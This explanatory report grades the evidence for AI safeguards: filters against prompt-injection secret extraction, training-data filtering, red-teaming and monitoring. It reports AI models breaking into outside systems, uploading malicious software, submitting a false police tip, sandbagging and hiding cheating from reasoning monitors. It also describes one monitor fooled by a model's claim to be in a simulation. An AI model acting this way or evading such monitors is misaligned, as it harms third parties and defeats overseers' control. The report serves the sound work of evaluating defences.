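The economics entry is the most favourable part of the form. The usable 2025 version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run Claude and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled. The rise in refusals was not statistically significant, but it was more noticeable on chemistry questions, so a chemistry teacher could have a worse experience than the average user.

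The final 2026 version adds about 1% to computing costs. In a month-long trial where it ran in the background, it would have refused 0.05% of real queries. Some of those queries may have been harmful, so the rate of mistaken refusals could be lower.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. In the paper's own comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. A sample of 5,000 conversations is too small to measure such low rates, since 0.073% of it is fewer than four conversations. The reduction in computing is much clearer, and it matters for safety because a company is more likely to leave a filter on if it needs little computing power.

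### A narrower claim

Some filters only have to stop a model from revealing a secret, which is a much simpler job than recognising weapons advice. Companies often put passwords or access codes in the hidden instructions they give a model, and users may try to extract them. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three such secrets and had an AI attacker revise its attempts to extract them for up to 500 rounds.

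With no defence, the model revealed all the secrets by the ninth round. Defences that relied on the model following security instructions all failed within 300 rounds. The only defence that didn't fail was an output filter in separate software, which blocked any answer containing text from the hidden instructions. Deep and colleagues report that it leaked nothing, but they give the number of attempts as 15,000 while describing six runs of 5,000 each, which would make 30,000.

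This comparison rates level 3, adaptive. The result is weaker evidence when counted as six failed campaigns than as 15,000 failed attempts. Even if 39% of such campaigns succeeded, six in a row would still fail 5% of the time. The filter's mechanism is a better reason for confidence. It checks each answer against a short list of known text, and an argument that persuades the model can't change the result of that check.

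It is easier to show that a filter blocks three exact strings than that it blocks weapons advice, because with the strings the evaluator can specify everything that would count as a failure. Useful weapons advice can take too many forms to list, and whether it is harmful may depend on the rest of the conversation.

The narrowness also limits how much the result shows. Deep and colleagues used exact text matching both to block leaks and to count them, so a reworded secret would pass the filter and go uncounted. Their clean result mostly confirms that the software works as designed. They acknowledge this gap and suggest adding a second check for meaning, which would bring back some of the difficulty of judging weapons advice.

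One of their other comparisons is weaker than it looks because no secret escaped with or without the output filter, which is a floor effect for the outcome that matters. With several defences combined, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something when the filter was off, and none did when it was on. But the worst of those leaks scored 0.1, and revealing even one secret would have scored at least 0.3, so the leaks were fragments of the instructions or the chatbot's name.

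Deep and colleagues built the filter they tested. Most of them work for a company that sells AI security testing, and they recommend its product in the paper, so their study gets the lowest independence grade. It is still enough for "promising", which can be based on a study by anyone.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can also remove dangerous material before the model learns from it. Researchers can test this with a controlled comparison, training one model on all the data and another on the filtered data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with models of 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. A milder version used a classifier to recheck some of those documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used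 for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on biology questions used as a proxy for knowledge about weapons. Multiple-choice tests can mislead, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, where random guessing would score 25%. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a version in which the model judged each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their knowledge of other subjects did not noticeably suffer. The study rates level 3.

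Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and used medical knowledge as the stand-in. Removing whole documents made their largest model about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. Removing only the medical words and word fragments lowered that fraction to less than a seven-thousandth. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging for larger models. The study rates level 4, though its exam questions were fixed.

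It is less clear how well the benefit lasts once people can download a model and train it further. O'Brien and colleagues found that their *Deep Ignorance* filter withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the removed subject, over ten times as much as safeguards added after training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing this filter would cost less than $100.

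Maiwald and colleagues also filtered virus data out of the training data for models that predict protein properties. The filter made the models moderately worse at tasks involving viruses, but retraining restored the lost performance for about $80 even in the largest model. Both estimates assume that the attacker has suitable data and the skill to use it. These may be harder to get than the money, but the cost would hardly deter an attacker who has them.

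Even so, Maiwald and colleagues report that strict filtering has proved harder to undo than any other safeguard so far for downloadable models. *DETER* (2026) uses strict filtering as its main baseline and asks whether developers could instead use the removed material to make a model harder to retrain on the subject it covers.

Retraining is not a concern for a model that stays on the developer's servers, but such a model may regain much of what the filter removed if it can search the web. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when a prompt supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could also find the information without the model.

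Data screening can also aim to keep out text that would teach a model to misbehave. In a stress test at Anthropic, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed that training data can pass such screening and still make a small model misbehave (*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*).

These studies covered research models. Several companies say they filter their commercial models' training data. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of them gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result, so the verdict for those models is "unknown: not reported".

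### The completed form

Each claim in the table below is that the filter at least halves the stated outcome compared with the same system without it, unless the row names another comparison. All the studies measured test results, so every outcome is a proxy. The verdicts apply to the versions tested, as of the test dates. Anthropic has since released newer models, so none of the verdicts covers the filters it uses today.

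Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the number of queries and failures for all four designs. According to the 2026 paper, three outside organisations also attacked various versions, but the paper doesn't report how many attempts they made or how many succeeded. The form records those results as missing.

The prototype gets a better verdict than the version people could use because only the prototype was tested against attacks that people had adapted to it, with an unfiltered model for comparison. Its refusal rate still makes it unusable as a product, which is why the form records economics separately from the verdict.

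| Claim | Ratings of the main evidence | Verdict | Why it is not higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 prototype halves successful attacks | Level 3, adaptive, developer | Promising | No independent study made the comparison |
| The usable 2025 version halves successful attacks | Level 3, fixed, developer; level 1, adaptive, developer | Unknown | The comparison used only fixed attacks, and the human attackers had no unfiltered copy |
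| The final 2026 version halves successful attacks | Level 1, adaptive, developer | Unknown | Nobody attacked an unfiltered copy in the contest |
| The final 2026 version halves serious failures compared with the older design | Level 2, adaptive, developer | Unknown: too small | One failure against 13 could be luck, and the protected models differed |
| The output check halves word-for-word leaks of secrets | Level 3, adaptive, developer | Promising | One study, by the people who built the filter |
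| The output check halves leaks of secrets in any wording | None | Unknown | The scoring could not detect reworded leaks |
| Filtering training data halves a model's lead over guessing on the removed subject, for users who can't retrain it or supply the missing information | Level 3, adaptive, developer; level 4, fixed, independent | Promising | No independent team tried adaptive prompts on a filtered language model |
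| That benefit survives $1,000 of retraining by someone who has the removed data | Level 4, adaptive, independent, but on protein models | Unknown | The direct evidence is against the claim, but "does not work" requires two such studies |

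## Grading the evidence for red-teaming

Companies make two claims for red-teaming. The first is that it measures risk, so a system that resists a skilled team is safer than one that doesn't. The second is that it reduces harm, because developers fix the faults that testers find. Either claim could be true without the other, since developers can measure risk without fixing the faults, and can fix faults without an accurate measure of risk.

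### What testers did and what changed

Criminologists distinguish process evaluation, which records what a programme did, from impact evaluation, which estimates what changed because of it. If a council sends youth workers to an estate, a process evaluation counts their visits and the teenagers they met, while an impact evaluation estimates how much vandalism the visits prevented.

Most published figures about red-teaming belong to process evaluation. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a document about the model's safety, reports over 700,000 hours of processor time spent on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Gray Swan contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. These figures show that the testers looked hard, but not that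 any product became safer.

The number of faults that red-teaming finds is ambiguous evidence of how safe a system is. Technology Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) points out that a company may find more harmful outputs because it has expanded its testing, not because its system has become more dangerous.

Process figures are still worth having. If a product is no safer after red-teaming, the rater needs to know whether the team found nothing or the developer ignored what the team found. The most useful figure is probably the share of reported faults that the developer fixed and retested.

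### Comparing success rates

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) say that attack success rates can be compared only if they stand for comparable quantities and each rate measures its quantity accurately.

An often-cited study did not meet the first condition when it reported that one jailbreaking method succeeded on 89% of forbidden requests and another on 31%. The method with the higher rate had 392 tries at each request, while the other had one. If a request has a 1% chance of success per try, it will succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time.

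Chouldechova and colleagues also showed how much repetition alone achieves. They sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to an old Meta model 50 times each, using a setting that made its answers more random. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaking methods had reached 88% with about as many tries, though with a different scorer. Some of the requests classed as harmful were innocent, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

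Scoring errors can break the second condition. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and an automated judge scores 80% of the answers from each correctly. The judge flags 76% of the first system's harmful answers and 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second system. The measured success rates are therefore 46% and 60%, even though the true rates are equal. A developer who reports only the judge's overall accuracy would hide this problem.

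Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, scored answers from three models twice, once with the mostly keyword-based rules of a popular testing tool and once with a language model. The two scorers disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of answers in six categories. Human experts may not settle such disagreements. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts who rated the same AI answers about mental health agreed poorly, especially on the items with the highest stakes. The experts seem to have held different views of what an AI system should do in such conversations.

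The testers' instructions matter too. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote the instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions. They gave each version to the same AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks in total on five models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. This difference may have other causes, because the original instructions also differed in other ways.

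The researchers deliberately varied how precisely the instructions named the harm. Attacks on one well-guarded model succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named "physical harm" in general, and about 5% of the time when they named something more specific. The model was apparently better at recognising and refusing specific dangers.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that the choice of instructions accounts for nearly as much variation in success as the choice of model. This probably doesn't hold in general, because their five models differed fairly little. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models, a much larger gap than the instructions produced.

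A rater can therefore compare models within one exercise if the testers, instructions, number of attempts and scoring are the same, and if someone has checked the scorer's errors on each model. Comparing one company's exercise with another's is much less reliable. These conditions don't apply to the oldest use of red-teaming, which is to show that a fault exists, because one confirmed attack is enough to show that.

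### What two teams miss

Changing the red team can affect the results more than changing its instructions. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an AI model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. On the same set of scenarios, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, while human red-teamers found one in 13%. A rater who had seen only the human results would have greatly overestimated GPT-5.1's safety.

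If two teams each list the faults they find, a rater can use the overlap to estimate how many faults both teams missed. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to count fish in a lake. Suppose team A finds 20 faults, team B finds 25, and 10 are on both lists. Team B found half of team A's faults. If it also found half of all the faults, there must be 50:

> 20 × 25 / 10 = 50

Together the teams found 35 different faults, so about 15 remain. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance alone means the total could plausibly be from about 40 to 70.

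The method assumes the system stays the same, so the developer can't fix team A's faults before team B starts. The teams must work independently, and someone has to judge correctly whether two reports describe the same fault. The simple formula also assumes all faults are equally easy to find.

That last assumption is the least realistic. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of past exercises, describes testers with limited time who kept probing one area of risk because it was easy to get harmful outputs there. Suppose 9 of the faults in the example are so easy to spot that any team would find them. Among the harder faults, team A found 11 and team B found 16, with 1 in common. The same formula gives 176 harder faults and 185 in all, so about 150 remain undiscovered instead of 15.

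An estimate based on a single fault that both teams found is very rough, but the direction of each bias is clear. When both teams find the easy faults, the overlap is too large and the estimated total is too low. The estimate is too high when the teams divide the work between them, describe the same fault in different words or report false alarms, because each of these leaves too little overlap.

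Studies of AI models that search for software flaws show both problems. Of the known flaws that models found in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), 85% turned up in all five repeated searches. Comparing two such searches would suggest that hardly any flaws remained, but the known flaws may be the ones that are easy to find. About half of the models' other reports appeared in only one search, and some of those may have been false alarms. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) counted only confirmed flaws and found that one search caught 68% to 91% of the flaws that two searches by the same model caught together.

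Comparisons of full fault lists from independent red teams are hard to find for AI systems. A company that hires two teams could publish how many faults each team found and how many both found, without revealing any of the faults.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that needs only one team. It builds on a classic estimate of the chance that the next animal a biologist sees will belong to a new species. If 12 kinds of failure each appear exactly once in 1,000 test tasks, the chance that the next task reveals a new kind is roughly 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%.

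Their version gives an upper limit that remains valid even if the developer checks it after every task and stops testing once it is low enough. It assumes that the test tasks resemble real use, or differ from it in a known way, so it suits accidents better than attacks.

### From the exercise to real use

A good measure of risk should also predict what happens outside the exercise. The American standards agency NIST (2025) had red-teamers and ordinary users try chatbots on harmless stand-in tasks, such as describing a television series without spoilers. It published example scores for three chatbots, on a scale where 10 is the riskiest.

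The television chatbot scored worse with ordinary users (4.29) than with red-teamers (3.55), but the whole difference came from the testers' questionnaires, which asked the two groups different questions. NIST's annotators, who read the conversations, rated red-teaming as slightly riskier than ordinary use for all three chatbots. This is mildly reassuring evidence that red-teamers didn't miss what users ran into, but three chatbots are too few to show that a worse red-team score predicts more harm.

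*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, accepts that red-teaming can measure how hard a dangerous capability is to reach, but calls for more research on how that difficulty relates to overall risk.

### Judging a find-and-fix process by its outcomes

Problem-oriented policing works much like red-teaming followed by repairs. Officers look for a recurring problem, such as thefts from one car park, instead of treating every call separately. They work out its cause, try a remedy and check the result. The remedies vary so much that the process might seem impossible to evaluate as a whole.

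Criminologists have evaluated problem-oriented policing by comparing crime with and without it. *When is problem-oriented policing most effective?* (2024) pooled such studies and found an average relative reduction in crime and disorder of 33.8%. For example, if incidents fell from 100 to 90 in a comparison area, they would fall from 100 to about 60 in an area that used problem-oriented policing.

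Effects varied widely and seemed larger when more agencies took part, but even shallow versions of the process reduced crime significantly. Someone who evaluated only the process might have judged those versions failures. The 33.8% figure can't be used to estimate the benefits of red-teaming, but evaluators can use the same method, comparing outcomes with and without red-teaming regardless of what faults the testers find.

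### Attacking the model again after the repairs

No published study appears to compare harm to users of red-teamed products with harm to users of similar products that weren't red-teamed. The closest evidence comes from attacking models before and after developers fix them. The second round needs attacks that weren't used in the first.

*ARES* (2026) describes an automated system that finds faults and repairs them. The discovery rate fell by about 93%, from 63.5% in the first search to 4.3% in a second search after the repairs. This evidence rates level 3 because it compares the same model with and without the repairs, and the second search counts as adaptive. But the system's developers ran both searches with their own method, which may have missed the same faults both times. They also warn that removing the remaining faults would typically make a model refuse too many harmless requests.

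Results on unfamiliar attacks are less consistent. *ReSI* (2026) put four models through repeated rounds of attack and repair and reported that the gains extended to attack strategies left out of training. In *AutoRed* (2025), training a small model on red-team data cut attack success by 25.2% on one unfamiliar test but barely changed it on another.

The largest example is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained partly on attacks from GPT-Red. In their paper *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept whole groups of tasks out of training, including software work by agents. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. One kind of attack worked about 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and about 4% of the time on GPT-5.6.

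That is a very large improvement, and red-teaming probably caused much of it. But GPT-5.6 also differs from GPT-5.1 in other ways, so the comparison rates level 2. GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and most of the test attacks. Attacks that people had written for an earlier contest also failed against GPT-5.6, but those attacks targeted older models.

Wallace and colleagues ran smaller, better-controlled experiments. A model trained against an attacker that was also learning became more robust than one trained against a fixed attacker. This result helps in choosing between kinds of red-teaming, but the experiments did not include a model given the same amount of training without attacks.

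The independence rating needs extra care here because one group can find the faults, fix them and then test the repairs. *Organization Matters* (2025), based on interviews with 15 red-teamers, found that the same people or units often did both the attacking and the defending. That may speed up repairs, but a team that overlooked a fault once may overlook it again. The rater should therefore record who ran the final test.

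### The two verdicts

The broad claims that red-teaming measures risk well and that it reduces harm are both rated "unknown". The table adds a narrower version of each that has enough evidence for a different verdict. For the measurement claims, the rater changes the form's design levels slightly, asking whether a study varied the red-teaming exercise while keeping the system the same.

| Claim | Ratings of the main evidence | Verdict | Reason |
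|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement: a better red-team result means less harm in real use | Level 1, field, independent | Unknown | The pilot covered three chatbots and harmless tasks, and did not measure harm |
| Measurement: exercises run in different ways give success rates within a factor of two for the same system | Level 4, adaptive, independent; level 3, adaptive, developer | Does not work | Instructions changed some rates by more than a factor of two, and a change of team by a factor of six |
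| Impact: finding and fixing faults reduces harm in real use | None | Unknown | No study compared harm with and without red-teaming |
| Impact: fixing faults at least halves the success of a new search by the same method | Level 3, adaptive, developer; level 2, adaptive, developer | Promising | No independent team repeated the search |

### A trial that a company could run

Suppose a company has 40 AI products. It randomly picks 20 to red-team and repair now, and does the same for the other 20 three months later. Just before the second group's turn, a new team attacks all 40 without knowing which ones have been repaired. The company also counts confirmed user reports of harm from each product. The delay is easy to justify if the red team couldn't have tested every product at once anyway, but the company should leave products that could cause severe harm out of the experiment.

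The main difficulty is diffusion of benefits. If all 40 products use the same model and the company retrains it to fix the first 20, the other 20 improve too, which hides the benefit. The trial suits repairs to individual products, such as a new filter or tighter limits on what an agent may do.

For a shared model, the company could instead randomise which faults it fixes first. Suppose its red team finds 60 kinds of fault and the company fixes 30 of them, chosen at random. A new team then tries fresh attacks of all 60 kinds. If the new team can still exploit 60% of the unfixed kinds, the trial has about a 90% chance of detecting a fall to 20% among the fixed kinds, but only about a one in three chance of detecting a fall to 40%.

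Fixing one kind of fault may also protect against others. The company can check for this by having the new team also attack an unrepaired copy of the model. The trial doesn't test the red team's search for faults, only the repairs, because the red team has already found all 60 kinds of fault. It would rate level 5 (adaptive). To run it, the company would only have to change the order of repairs it was already planning.

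## Grading the evidence for monitoring

Monitoring prevents harm only if several steps all succeed. Suppose an AI agent that manages a company's files tries to delete the customer database. The monitor has to flag the attempt, a reviewer has to recognise that the attempt is serious, and someone has to stop the agent before the database is gone.

If agents make 100 such attempts, the monitor might flag 90, and reviewers might recognise 72 of those as serious and stop 36 in time. The company can truthfully advertise a 90% detection rate, although monitoring has prevented only 36% of the deletions. Raising detection to 99% would save about four more databases, while stopping 80% of the recognised attempts in time, instead of half, would save about 22 more.

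Monitoring can also prevent harm by deterring people. Some people won't try to commit fraud on a service if they believe its operator is watching, and a count of flags would not measure this effect.

Most AI studies of monitoring measure only the flagging step. Researchers can test thousands of flags in an afternoon, but the later steps depend on staff, working hours and what the company lets its reviewers do.

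### Why most flags are false

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose one exchange in 100,000 between users and a chatbot is harmful. The monitor flags 90% of the harmful exchanges and, by mistake, 0.1% of the harmless ones. In 10 million exchanges, 100 are harmful and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless ones:

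> 90 / (90 + 10,000) = 0.9%

Fewer than one flag in 100 is real. The table shows how the same monitor performs when harm is more common.

| Harmful exchanges | Real flags per 10 million exchanges | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90,000 | 9,900 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |

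A laboratory test in which half the examples are harmful will make a monitor look far more precise than it will be in use, where harmful examples are much rarer.

Whether 0.9% is good enough depends on what the company does with a flag. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each would need about 340 hours for all of them, or roughly eight working weeks. That time would be worth spending if the 90 real cases are attempts to build weapons. If the company banned every flagged user automatically, it would punish about 111 innocent people for each guilty one.

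A second check can raise the share of flags that are real. If it confirms 90% of the real flags and 1% of the false ones, 81 real cases and 100 false alarms remain, so 45% of the confirmed flags are real, but overall detection falls from 90% to 81%. The improvement will be smaller if both checks make the same mistakes, such as confusing chemistry homework with weapons research.

Anthropic ran a real search of this kind after Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The first stage scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and passed 9.2 million to Claude for closer review. The review found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, or one for every 2.3 million transcripts reviewed, and no others as serious. The first stage looked only for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, so most of the transcripts it passed on were not false alarms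 in the usual sense, but Claude still had to read them.

A company that monitors for rare harms can easily learn how many of its flags are false, but missed cases are much harder to count. In the chatbot example, the 10 harmful exchanges that the monitor missed are scattered among nearly 10 million unflagged ones. An auditor would have to read about a million of those to expect to find one, so the company can't learn its detection rate just by sampling its own traffic.

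### What cameras do to crime

Public surveillance cameras depend on a similar chain, and criminologists have spent decades measuring the final outcome, crime. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) pooled 76 studies from 40 years of research. It updated Welsh and Farrington's 2002 review and, like that review, included only studies with a control area. Overall, crime was 13% lower with cameras. The table shows some of the variation behind that average, as summarized in the College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)* (2015, last updated 2021).

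| Where or how the cameras operated | Effect on crime |
|---|---|
| Car parks (8 studies) | 37% lower |
| Residential areas (16 studies) | 12% lower |
| Town and city centres (33 studies) | No significant effect |
| Operators watched the cameras and could respond | 15% lower |
| No active monitoring | No significant effect |
| Several other measures, such as lighting and fences, alongside | 34% lower |
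| Cameras alone or with one other measure | No significant effect |

Cameras reduced vehicle crime and property crime by about 14% each but had no significant overall effect on violence. The 13% average is therefore a poor forecast for almost any particular scheme. For example, a council that put unwatched cameras in its city centre to stop fights would have little reason to expect a benefit.

The evidence on city centres is less settled than the table suggests. A trade news article, SecurityWorldMarket's *CCTV can be effective in more settings than previously thought* (2018), reports that the researchers also pooled only the largest effect from each study and found a 17% reduction in city centres. They offered this as an upper bound, and it shows how much choosing favourable outcomes can change a result. The article also mentions a separate review of high-quality studies, which found reductions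 of 24% to 28% in streets and underground stations.

The comparison between watched and unwatched cameras also has a weakness. Cities that pay people to watch cameras may have better-run police forces, so part of the difference may come from the policing. Active monitoring falls under implementation in EMMIE.

Later work has not overturned the 2019 review. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing lists a 2020 review in which schemes run by security personnel brought the largest reductions in crime. *The internationalisation of cctv surveillance* (2022) revisited the evidence as cameras spread worldwide, but the Youth Endowment Fund's *CCTV Technical Report* (2023) still treated the 2019 review as the latest systematic review.

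### Newark

Newark, New Jersey, provides a more direct test of whether the response matters. CrimeSolutions reports that installing police-monitored cameras there had no significant effect on most measures of crime. Two operators watched 146 cameras and put what they saw in the same queue as emergency calls. Operators told researchers that they often didn't report incidents because the offenders would be gone before a police car came, so the slow response had weakened the earlier steps as well.

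In 2011, researchers and the city's police ran a randomised trial in 38 camera areas. An extra operator watched half of the areas on four evenings a week for 11 weeks, and two patrol cars responded only to that operator. The extra operators reported 74 incidents, compared with four from the same areas in the same weeks of the previous year. During the patrol hours, violent crime was 48% lower than in the other areas and disorder was 49% lower.

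This is a small level 5 study with field pressure. It had only about a 30% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, and trials with so little power tend to exaggerate the effects they find. It also changed the watching and the response together, so it can't show which mattered more.

The drug results are perhaps the most useful for a rater. About three-quarters of the operators' reports concerned drugs, yet drug incidents did not fall. Violence did fall, although few reports were about it. Anyone who had judged the scheme by its reports would have expected drug incidents to fall and violence not to.

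How well AI monitoring works probably depends on setting and response in the same way. Monitoring a company's own coding agents is a little like monitoring a car park, because the company knows what the agents should be doing, controls their routes out of its systems and can stop them at once. Monitoring a public chatbot is more like monitoring a busy city centre. A good result for the coding agents would be weak evidence about the chatbot, even if the company used the same monitor for both.

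### Reading a model's reasoning

Many AI monitors read a model's chain of thought. In December 2025 OpenAI introduced evaluations of "monitorability", or how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from evidence such as this reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the test data so that other developers could report the same metrics.

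Incomplete reasoning can still be useful. A model doing long multiplication may leave out 2 × 2 = 4, and a monitor that can fill in this step can still follow the calculation.

*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which reports results for 12 models on six of the evaluations, describes three types of evaluation. In each, a second model, the monitor, reads the first model's reasoning but not its final answer. An intervention evaluation adds an outside influence, such as a hint, and tests whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the influence affected the model. A process evaluation tests whether the reasoning reveals the steps needed to solve a task. An outcome-property evaluation tests whether the monitor can use the reasoning to predict some property of the answer.

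Researchers summarise the results in a single score. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) calculates it by multiplying the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags by the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. The monitor in the chatbot example would score 0.90 × 0.999, or about 0.90. A monitor that caught 90% of harmful exchanges but flagged 10% of harmless ones would score 0.81. The scores differ by only 0.09, but in 10 million exchanges the second monitor would raise a million false alarms instead of 10,000.

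A third monitor with 81% detection and no false alarms would also score 0.81. The score is useful for comparing how readable different models' reasoning is, but a company choosing a monitor needs the detection and false alarm rates separately.

Guan and colleagues also found an error that raters could make. One evaluation tested whether a monitor could spot sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose. The score appeared to fall late in a model's training because the model had nearly stopped sandbagging, but the drop could be misread as a sign that the model had begun to hide its reasoning.

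The evaluators ran each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without, and kept the problems on which the unwanted behaviour was more common with the intervention. When an intervention has no effect, chance alone will make it appear to have one on about half of the problems. The monitor then lost marks for failing to detect sandbagging that hadn't happened.

The new method uses 60% of the runs to decide whether a problem shows a real effect and the other 40% to score the monitor, so a lucky result in the first group can't inflate the score. With this correction, so few problems qualified late in training that the evaluators would have reported no score. The earlier method had produced a bad score when the correct result was "unknown".

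*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reports that reading a model's reasoning helps a great deal in some settings and is unreliable in others. Training can weaken a monitor, deliberately or as a side effect. When the researchers trained a model to write shorter reasoning, which saves computing, its reasoning became less informative. Further training recovered 56% of the loss on one set of science questions while keeping 80% of the computing savings.

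In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues studied a small coding model whose reasoning no longer showed when it cheated. A monitor caught 1.4% of its cheats before the extra training and 37.4% afterwards. The monitor raised false alarms on 3.9% of solutions without cheating, which is tolerable where cheating is common. For the chatbot with one harmful exchange in 100,000, the same rate would produce 390,000 false alarms in 10 million exchanges.

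These are mostly good comparisons of the same model under different conditions, so many reach level 3. But the evaluators chose the tasks in advance, and none of the scores includes a reviewer or a response.

### When flags fall

Changes in monitorability also make flag counts harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less monitorable than Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

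OpenAI believes that Astra behaves better, and its other tests support that. But the number of flags depends on both how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it. If the detection rate had dropped from 90% to 45%, flags would have halved with no improvement in behaviour. A drop that large seems unlikely, especially if the monitor also reads the agent's actions. A rater should still ask for a test of both models on known cases of misbehaviour before concluding that fewer flags mean less misbehaviour.

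A better monitor can also raise the number of flags, just as more red-teaming can turn up more faults. The College of Policing notes that cameras can raise recorded crime by revealing offences that nobody would have reported.

### The false tip and the missing transcripts

Real incidents can test parts of the chain that laboratory studies leave out. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising tasks on randomly selected web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information on a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found that it had been marked as spam and never forwarded.

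Anthropic's monitoring did not prevent the false tip or lead the company to tell the police in time to matter. The website's handling of spam limited the harm. The case shows that a delay of well over two months is possible, but not how long such delays usually are. The dates also do not show how much of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip. Late detection still has some value, since the company said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

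Monitoring can also miss incidents because it doesn't cover every transcript, as Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents show. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of exercises in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August it discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. Even a perfect monitor would have missed that incident if it had read only the transcripts in the original search. A detection rate measured on the transcripts a monitor reads doesn't account for incidents in the rest.

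Anthropic then replayed the incidents to see whether its monitors would have caught them. The original exercises had run without the safeguards that protect released models. Anthropic says that its new live monitors, which can block an action, catch such behaviour reliably. The cyber classifiers on one released model would have blocked all three of the main incidents, and the classifiers that supervise autonomous work in its products would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true.

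Replaying real incidents is much better than inventing test cases, and Anthropic was right to publish the miss. But three incidents are very few. A monitor that blocks only 37% of such incidents would block three in a row 5% of the time. Anthropic also built some of these monitors after it knew what had happened. As with filters, the rater needs to know how often these monitors interrupt ordinary work.

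One clear advantage of the live monitors is that they connect the flag to a response. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI sends more serious alerts about its internal coding agents to human reviewers within 30 minutes. That could be fast enough to interrupt the runs in Anthropic's incidents, which each lasted 10 to 34 hours, but it is too slow to stop a false police tip, which an agent can submit in seconds.

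### Counts without denominators

OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents has produced the largest set of figures from real-world use. According to IT Brief UK, a trade news site, the company monitored tens of millions of agent sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from red-teaming, and no real conversation triggered an alert at the highest severity level. A small team can read the roughly 200 flagged conversations a month.

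A low number of alerts could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. Better evidence is that the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, along with others that they had not. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If there were five, the true detection rate could be as low as 55%, but if there were 50, it is probably above 94%. Even then, the figure would apply only to misbehaviour that employees can notice, and the monitor is most needed for misbehaviour that they can't.

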